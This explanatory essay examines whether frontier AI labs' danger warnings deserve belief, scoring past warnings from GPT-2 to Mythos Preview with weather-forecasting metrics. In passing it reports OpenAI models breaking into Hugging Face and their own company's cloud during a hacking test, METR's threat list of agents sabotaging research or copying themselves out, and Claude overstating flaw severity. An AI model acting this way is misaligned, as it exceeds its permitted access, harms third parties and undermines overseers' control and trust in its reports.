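# Can a frontier AI lab issue an emergency warning that is believed?

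## What is an emergency warning from an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or escaping the developers' control. An emergency warning would be a lab's claim that a particular model has shown such a capability, along with a request that other people act on it within days or weeks.

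Labs have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI for years, often in much looser terms than an emergency warning would use. The phrase "the labs' warnings" covers several different things, and it is hard to say whether anyone should believe them without first telling them apart.

### Why a lab may see a danger first

Frontier AI companies usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and revision before releasing them, if they release them at all, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. New dangers therefore tend to appear inside the company first. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, makes this point about cyberattacks and bioweapon design in particular.

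An AI model may be dangerous before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists things an AI agent could attempt while only its developers were using it: sabotaging research, copying itself out of company hardware, and recruiting human supporters. A test just before release would come too late for any of these. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

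Sources disagree about how much earlier insiders learn of new capabilities than outsiders do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its o1 model secret for ten, but Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* adds that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them, so staff no longer have much of a head start. Reporting from late 2026 suggests a larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Both accounts could be right if competition speeds up the release of models a lab thinks are safe enough, while the lab holds back the models that worry it most. An emergency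 warning would concern the models held back.

### Four kinds of message

A *general risk statement* is a warning about where AI is heading, with no specific finding and no date. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay about AI's risks, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Such a statement can hardly be a false alarm in the strict sense, because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If so, the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the warnings were wrong or that they worked. Someone who has read ten such essays and seen no disaster may feel that all ten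 were false alarms, but nobody could determine whether they were.

A *precautionary notice* is an announcement that a lab cannot rule out a danger and is therefore switching on safeguards. Amodei's November essay contains something close to one, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The passage says that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If the next model turns out to be harmless, that would not show the delay was a mistake, since Anthropic never claimed the model was dangerous. Mackie, a researcher on warnings, compares this to fire insurance in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, where buying a policy is not a mistake just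 because the house never burns down. To call a precautionary notice a false alarm, a critic has to show that the lab could have ruled out the danger with what it knew at the time, or that it issues so many notices that its threshold must be too low.

A *specific finding* is a claim that a named model has done a named dangerous thing, which others could in principle check. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government. The announcement identified neither the models nor the vulnerable systems, so it is a specific finding mainly for the officials who received the details, and everyone else has to take much of it on trust. A specific finding is a false alarm if somebody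 checks and the model did not find or do what was claimed. If the weaknesses are real, the finding was correct even if no criminal ever exploits them.

An *emergency warning* adds the request and the deadline. The cryptography announcement stopped short of one. The two companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", supported the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. It would have been an emergency warning if they had told every bank to replace its encryption within two weeks. Such a warning could also have gone wrong in more ways. The capability might not have existed, or it might have existed but left the banks a year to act instead of two weeks. Or the warning might have been entirely accurate, the banks might have acted, and nothing bad would then have happened,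 which to an outsider would look just like a false alarm.

### Being heard, being believed and being acted on

Disaster researchers have long known that a warning can fail at several points. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews their work and divides the response into understanding a warning, believing it, seeing that it applies to oneself, and deciding what to do. Along the way, people look to others for confirmation, which researchers call "milling". They do this whatever the hazard or source, so they almost always delay between receiving an alert and taking protective action. Some of that delay has nothing to do with distrust, since people who fully accept a hurricane warning still collect their children first.

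The cryptography findings had trouble at an early point in this sequence. On 2 December, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported, three US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The officials added that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption at once. The next day Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, covered the story under a headline that had the agency telling "everyone" to drop compromised systems. The article underneath was more careful and pointed out that no AI company had publicly announced such a break. Still, anyone who read only the headline heard a warning that the officials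 had not given. (In fairness to the headline writer, "no immediate threat" and "accelerate immediately" are not easy to hold together.)

Whether officials believe a warning also does not determine whether they act on it. An official may fully accept a lab's warning but have no legal power to do anything. Another may think the warning is probably wrong and act anyway because the precaution is minor, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. A lab that wants a particular step taken may therefore succeed without being fully believed, or may need much more than belief, such as an official with the legal power to act.

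What counts as success depends on who is listening:

- **The public** can press politicians to act and can protect itself a little, but it usually cannot check a technical claim, and a lab may have good reason to withhold the details that would let it.
- **Legislators** can change the rules, though rarely in two weeks. Amodei's November essay, which proposes principles for a future law, suits that audience and that pace.
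- **Security agencies** can receive secret evidence, test it and pass a warning on under their own name. Anthropic and OpenAI went to the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.
- **Rival labs** may have the skill to check a finding, and may be about to build the same thing. They also have a commercial reason to suspect any warning that would slow them down.
- **Foreign governments** have the least reason to trust an American company, but some dangers cannot be contained without them. Amodei welcomes an agreement between the White House and China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

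Maheshwari and colleagues explain that Californian, New York and European rules already require frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. These reports give regulators regular information, whereas an emergency warning is an alarm that someone has to answer by a certain date.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Weather forecasters have a standard way to score warnings, and most of the evidence on false alarms uses their vocabulary. There are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is a warning followed by the event. A *miss* is an event without a warning. A *false alarm* is a warning without the event. When there is no warning and no event, forecasters count a *correct negative*. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, illustrates the scoring with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

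| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain forecast** | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| **No rain forecast** | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| **Total** | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false alarms. Here it is 38 out of 120, or 0.32, so about one rain forecast in three was wrong. The *hit rate* is the share of events that forecasters predicted, which is 82 out of 105, or 0.78. Either figure is misleading alone, because a forecaster could get a perfect hit rate by predicting rain every day, or have hardly any false alarms by predicting it only when it was already raining. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, at least for rare events. The forecasts in the table were right on 83 per cent of days, but someone who never forecast rain would have been right on 71 per cent.

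The false-alarm *rate* is the share of dry days on which the forecasters had predicted rain, 38 out of 260, or 0.15. Even specialists confuse its name with that of the ratio. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest, Hayden and colleagues, 2007) uses "false alarm rate" for the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio. That ratio was 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, so only about one warning in four came before a confirmed tornado.

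A high ratio does not necessarily mean that forecasters are doing badly. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where missing it may cost so much that it makes sense to warn too often on purpose. The same reasoning would apply to an AI capability that could cause a catastrophe, but only until people stop responding. Estimating how soon that happens requires evidence on the cry-wolf effect (a fall in belief or response caused by earlier false alarms).

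A two-by-two table also has no category for a *close call*, a warning after which the event nearly happens, or happens nearby or in a weaker form. If a tornado crosses the next county instead, the warning counts as a false alarm in the county that received it, although people there may conclude that the forecasters were right to worry. Mackie uses "near miss" differently, for a potentially harmful event that came without a warning and did no harm. She reports that the public sometimes struggles to tell near misses from false alarms, and that people vary widely in what they take "false alarm" to mean.

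These measures are hard to apply to AI labs. Weather services issue thousands of warnings and learn within hours whether each one was right. A lab might issue only one emergency warning in its existence, which would make its false-alarm ratio either 0 or 1. It is also unclear whether to count every quiet day or every model that passed its tests as a correct negative, and without that count the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The false-alarm ratio requires only a list of warnings and agreement on what followed each one, but even that is hard to get for general risk statements.

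### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier lab tells its government that a model it has not released can take over the control systems of electricity grids without human help. The lab has seen the model do this repeatedly on realistic copies of those systems. It believes a rival is about three months behind and may not notice the capability in its own model, or may release it anyway. Grid operators would need about eleven weeks to repair the weaknesses, which leaves the government roughly two weeks to decide. The lab asks the government to order the repairs and to have someone examine the rival's model.

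The three-month gap is realistic. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The lab is making three claims, and some are easier to check than others. Government experts with access to the model could test the capability themselves, perhaps within days. The estimate about the rival is much less certain, because the rival keeps its unreleased models secret and the lab is partly guessing. The two-week deadline depends on that guess and on the repair time, which grid operators know better than the lab does. An official could reasonably accept the first claim and doubt the other two. The official will also notice that the lab would gain commercially if the government delayed its rival, whether or not the lab has thought about that.

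The outcome also may not settle who was right. If the government does nothing and the grid fails four months later, the warning was correct. If the grid stays up instead, most people will call the warning a false alarm, even if the rival had the capability and happened to keep it under control. If the government orders the repairs and nothing happens, the lab will say the warning worked and its critics will say there was never any danger. The critics could be proved wrong only if someone had kept the model and the unrepaired copies of the control systems, and let outsiders run the test again.

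## How have the labs' warnings since 2019 turned out?

The best-known warnings from frontier labs run from February 2019 to the summer of 2026. None was a full emergency warning, although Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came close. A warning counts as *borne out* if events or outside checks confirmed the lab's claim, a *false alarm* if they contradicted it, *partly borne out* if some of the claim held up, and *not yet decidable* if the evidence so far can't settle it. It helps to score a lab's claim about what a model can do separately from its claim about what will follow, since a lab can be right about one and wrong about the other.

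### GPT-2 (2019)

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It released a much smaller model but withheld the full one, along with its training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The notice was precautionary and fairly humble: OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

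The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had mostly reacted badly. Some said the model was nothing special, and some said OpenAI was withholding it only to get media attention. People have therefore suspected labs of using warnings as advertising since the warnings began.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman 2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, described the gaps between stages as time to study risks and benefits. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model. Nvidia had by then trained a version more than five times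 larger than the full GPT-2.

Research done in those months gave OpenAI's fears some support. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. That evidence came from a period when the public had only the smaller versions.

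OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is best described as partly borne out. The model could do roughly what OpenAI feared, but nobody showed that it did much harm. Someone who counts only actual harm would have good grounds to call the warning a false alarm.

### The extinction statement and the biology notices (2023–2025)

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence general warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. The three companies withheld no models and went on training larger ones.

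The statement can't yet be judged right or wrong. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct, so each further year of survival can only make the signatories look worse. They said that the risk deserved priority, not that extinction would happen. That could be true even if the odds were one in a hundred, in which case extinction would very probably not happen.

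In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI issued precautionary notices about particular models. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are tighter protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. On 17 July OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, its "High" rating for biology, which is meant for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

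The number of attacks can't show whether these notices were right, because few people try to make biological weapons, and anyone who asked either model for help would have faced the new safeguards. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview rated the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and attributed this partly to the company's safeguards. The rating therefore doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without them.

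We could learn more from a capability test. Anthropic keeps versions of its models that have no safeguards, and it runs trials that measure how much a model helps people with virology procedures. If novices using a model without safeguards did no better than novices using a search engine, the precaution would have been unnecessary, though perhaps still reasonable given what the company knew at the time. Until outsiders can see such results for the 2025 models, they can't settle whether either notice was warranted.

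### Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

Three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic also announced a model it would not release publicly, Mythos Preview. Before staff began using it on 24 February, the company spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage internal systems, its first review of this kind. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The first group in this programme, called Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic held the model back at its own discretion and was not required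 to do so by its scaling policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. In a separate technical post, Anthropic called on the industry to begin urgent action. The call set no deadline, but it brings the announcement close to an emergency warning.

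#### The objection that nobody could check

More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic said it would be irresponsible to describe them. That was a good reason for secrecy, but it left outsiders with very little to examine. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news analysis, pointed out that the company had not said how many of the flaws anyone had validated. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus cited the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf and bet that the model was probably not as bad as claimed, though he admitted that he hadn't been able to try it.

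Other sceptics accepted most of the facts but found the announcement overdramatic. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, told Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". He said many of his colleagues saw Mythos as more of what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. These doubts are a weaker reason to ignore the warning than they first seem, because experts can see a dangerous capability coming for years and still be in trouble when it arrives.

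#### What independent testers found

The first outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models and had early access to Mythos. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

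The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

These networks were easy targets, with no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Martin compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute appropriately concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, and said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

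Some of the limits didn't last. In mid-May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten.

The institute's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a capable attacker. They don't bear on Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws in the world's software; someone had to check that claim bug by bug.

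#### Were the flaws real?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, gave the first detailed figures. The company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier model had found two versions before. The fixes are fairly good evidence that those flaws were real, because software makers usually confirm a bug before changing their code.

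Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws. Claude rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws but only 62.4 per cent to be as serious as Claude had said.

Developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found this "fishy" and objected that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, that some patches go unannounced, and that the volunteers who maintain much of this software were overwhelmed. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The explanation is plausible, but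 it doesn't address Schneier's complaint about the missing details.

By September more could be checked, and the results were less flattering. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Only 2,736 of the 26,153 claimed findings were in the ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, more than twice the ledger's figure, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

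The withdrawals led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten findings were real. They are a reason for doubt, but the ledger can't yet show the true rate. More than 2,000 reports were still waiting for a fix, and withdrawing a bad report is probably quicker than repairing a real flaw, so bad reports may well be overrepresented among the cases settled first. The evidence that Claude exaggerated severity is stronger, because both the security firms and the maintainers found that it did.

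#### Did attackers use them?

Discoveries of serious software flaws rose sharply after the April announcement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that 21 major software makers and projects published more than 3.5 times as many in June as in the busiest month before Mythos. It cautioned that some of the rise may reflect more people looking for them.

Attacks rose much less than the number of published flaws. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a July study, reports that newly published flaws were up 45 per cent on the previous six months, while known exploited flaws were up 10 per cent. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the normal rate for any flaw. They had used one of the 126 Glasswing findings that had reached the main public catalogue. Garrity called the impact so far "real but modest", but noted that evidence of attacks often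 surfaces months later.

The evidence from the autumn was mixed. In October researchers using AI found two decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Lake (2026) reported in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that the US cybersecurity agency had at first seen no attacks using the flaws, but five days later confirmed attacks and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Anthropic had worried that flaws would be found faster than they could be fixed, as happened here, although these flaws were not found by Mythos.

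Then in November Microsoft 365, American air traffic, two large banks and a classified government network all had outages within six days. Nicole Perlroth, who is well known in cybersecurity, said hundreds of people had messaged her to ask whether the world was ending. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that no company or agency called any of the outages an attack, and that most of them happened during changes or repairs. The US secretary of state observed that patching flaws can temporarily disrupt a system. If that was the cause here, some of the disruption came from precautions against attack. Lichtenberg also found that the year's count of published flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total, while the number needing urgent repair had hardly grown.

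#### The release

Anthropic had made wider access depend on better safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalled. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. A sceptic could make something of that speed. But the public did not get the dangerous part, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), because Anthropic blocked cybersecurity requests and sent them to a weaker model. (Later that month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a time.)

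Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do was confirmed, though its severity ratings were lowered. Its warning of severe consequences cannot yet be judged, partly because the company withheld the full capability from most of the people who might have caused them.

### HAWK and AES (July 2026)

On 28 July Anthropic published two specific findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. The more important one concerned HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was in the third round of a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK's security depends on. This cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key for HAWK's smallest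 version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removed much of its appeal.

Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding this. Mythos took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

A sceptic could test the result without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics. The company published code that runs the whole attack, so a sceptic could run it and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic had given HAWK's designers the details in June, before going public, and the scheme was later withdrawn from the contest.

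The second finding was harder to check. AES, probably the most closely studied encryption method in use, scrambles data in ten rounds in its 128-bit version, and researchers often attack weakened versions to learn how strong the full one is. Mythos made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is far more than is possible, so nobody can test it by running it. Mythos needed about a week to devise the attack. Two of Anthropic's researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. If the finding had been an emergency with two weeks to act, the deadline would have passed before the lab's own staff were sure.

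Both findings proved correct. Neither was a warning of immediate harm, since Anthropic said plainly that no working system was affected. It also suggested that researchers start considering how to respond when an AI finds a weakness that does matter in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI made their joint announcement about internet cryptography a little over four months later.

### The Hugging Face break-in (July 2026)

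The most alarming event in the record came without a public warning. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. The agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the intrusion and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out while taking a hacking test, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

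OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's models had also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems. OpenAI said the models behaved this way because they were trying to complete the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

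The victim's earlier account of the break-in confirms OpenAI's admission, but the admission came too late to serve as a warning. A forecaster would count this as a miss, an event that nobody warned of in time, and an awkward one because OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Critics who complain that labs warn too much rarely count misses. The break-in also gives limited support to the labs' general statements about losing control of AI, since getting out of a test environment to pass a hacking exam is far less serious than threatening human survival.

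### The scored record

| Date | Claim | Kind of message | What the lab did | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | People could misuse GPT-2 to deceive at scale | Precautionary notice | Held back the full model for nine months | Partly borne out |
| May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | General risk statement | Withheld nothing | Not yet decidable |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help someone make weapons | Precautionary notice | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Not yet decidable |
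| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might help novices cause biological harm | Precautionary notice | Released it with extra safeguards | Not yet decidable |
| April 2026 | Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws by itself | Specific finding | Gave access only to selected partners | Borne out |
| April 2026 | The consequences could be severe | Precautionary notice, with a call for urgent action | Same restriction | Not yet decidable |
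| July 2026 | HAWK is much weaker than its designers thought | Specific finding | Told the designers, then published | Borne out |
| July 2026 | A weakened AES is easier to attack than thought | Specific finding | Published | Borne out |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Specific finding, after the event | Admitted it five days after the victim's disclosure | Borne out, but a miss as a warning |

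All four specific findings proved correct, and the one general statement remains undecided. The comparison somewhat favors the specific findings. A lab that reports what its model has already done will be right unless it misread its tests or lied, whereas a general statement is about the future. Labs also choose which findings to publish. And all four findings concern computer security, where outsiders can often check a finding by running code, while testing a finding about a biological weapon by trying it would be dangerous.

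The record therefore gives some reason to believe a lab that says its model has done a particular thing, but much less reason to accept its prediction of how bad the consequences will be. Even within the Mythos findings, the claim that the flaws existed held up better than the claim about how serious they were.

The false-alarm ratio for this record could be anywhere from zero to 0.83, depending on which claims count as warnings and which count as false. Excluding Hugging Face, which wasn't a warning, there are eight claims. None is an outright false alarm, so a generous assessor would put the ratio at zero. A harsh assessor might count GPT-2 and all four undecided claims as false, which makes five out of eight, or 0.63. That is still lower than the 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003. But the same assessor could fairly object that HAWK and AES weren't warnings of danger, and dropping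 them raises the ratio to five out of six, or 0.83.

It is still unclear whether the Mythos warning was right, which shows how hard it is to judge a precaution. There has been no wave of catastrophic attacks, which could mean that Anthropic exaggerated, that partners repaired the software in time, or that withholding the model kept a powerful tool from attackers. Repairs can't explain much of the absence of attacks on open-source software, where the ledger listed only 202 fixes by September. Withholding the model is a better explanation, since most of the flaws stayed unpatched and secret, but exaggeration would also explain it.

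A better test will come when anyone can use models this good at hacking without restrictions, which Anthropic expects before long. A jump in attacks would suggest that the April warning was right and that holding Mythos back gave developers time to prepare. If attacks stayed flat, the warning would look overdone, but that wouldn't be conclusive, because developers would have had many more months to fix their software by then.

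## Have the labs' warnings really been discounted?

Whether people would believe a lab in an emergency depends partly on how much credibility the labs have already lost. Some doubters run labs themselves. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Dario Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a serious employment crisis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. By September, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were also giving warnings, describing AI as entering a scary, uncontrollable phase, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

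### The doubters' case

Some doubters point to the labs' motives, others to their record or their conduct.

Some critics question the labs' motives, arguing that warnings of danger advertise how powerful the technology is. Serazio (2026), a communication professor, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies needing enormous investment must seem to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. The timing helps this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing potentially record-breaking stock-market listings in early September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic has since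 gone public. Critics also suspect the labs of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, raises both the advertising and the regulatory suspicions. It calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

If the warnings are aimed at consumers, they are poor marketing. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, and Altman complained that the doom talk hadn't helped. Serazio's argument is more plausible for investors, who may like hearing that a company's product is powerful enough to be frightening. Even then, a motive to exaggerate means that listeners need some other reason to believe the claim, not that the claim is false.

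Jones lists old alarms about mass unemployment, imminent "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and writes that none of it has come to pass. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, was only months away. That prediction failed, but most of the alarms on Jones' list had no date, so they haven't failed in the same way. Loss of control is also an odd example to choose in October 2026, a few months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jones does take seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure, but he complains that constant hyperbole makes such risks harder to take seriously.

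The simplest argument for discounting the warnings is that the people giving them keep building the technology. The usual reply is that a lab that stopped alone would just fall behind its rivals. That worry motivated "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that lab employees published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs. By early August there were 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

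The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter wasn't a revolt against management either, since Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it (Axios, 2026, *AI's manifesto war*). A doubter could fairly say that the signatories gave up very little by signing. But someone who expects rivals to build a dangerous system anyway may give a sincere warning and keep working. A cynic would keep working too, so outsiders can't learn much from the continued work.

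In a reply that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that "go back decades". He added that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and called this the fairest criticism of them.

Polling gives Amodei some support. In a May poll of 2,064 American adults, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power", although 71 per cent also thought they were doing it to advance science and medicine. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and decades-old distrust can't explain such a recent change. The labs' warnings don't easily explain it either, because the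 labs were giving them throughout those two years. If Amodei is right, people who distrust a lab for being a company would have the same reason to distrust its emergency warning.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at Anthropic for four months and had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

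Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours.

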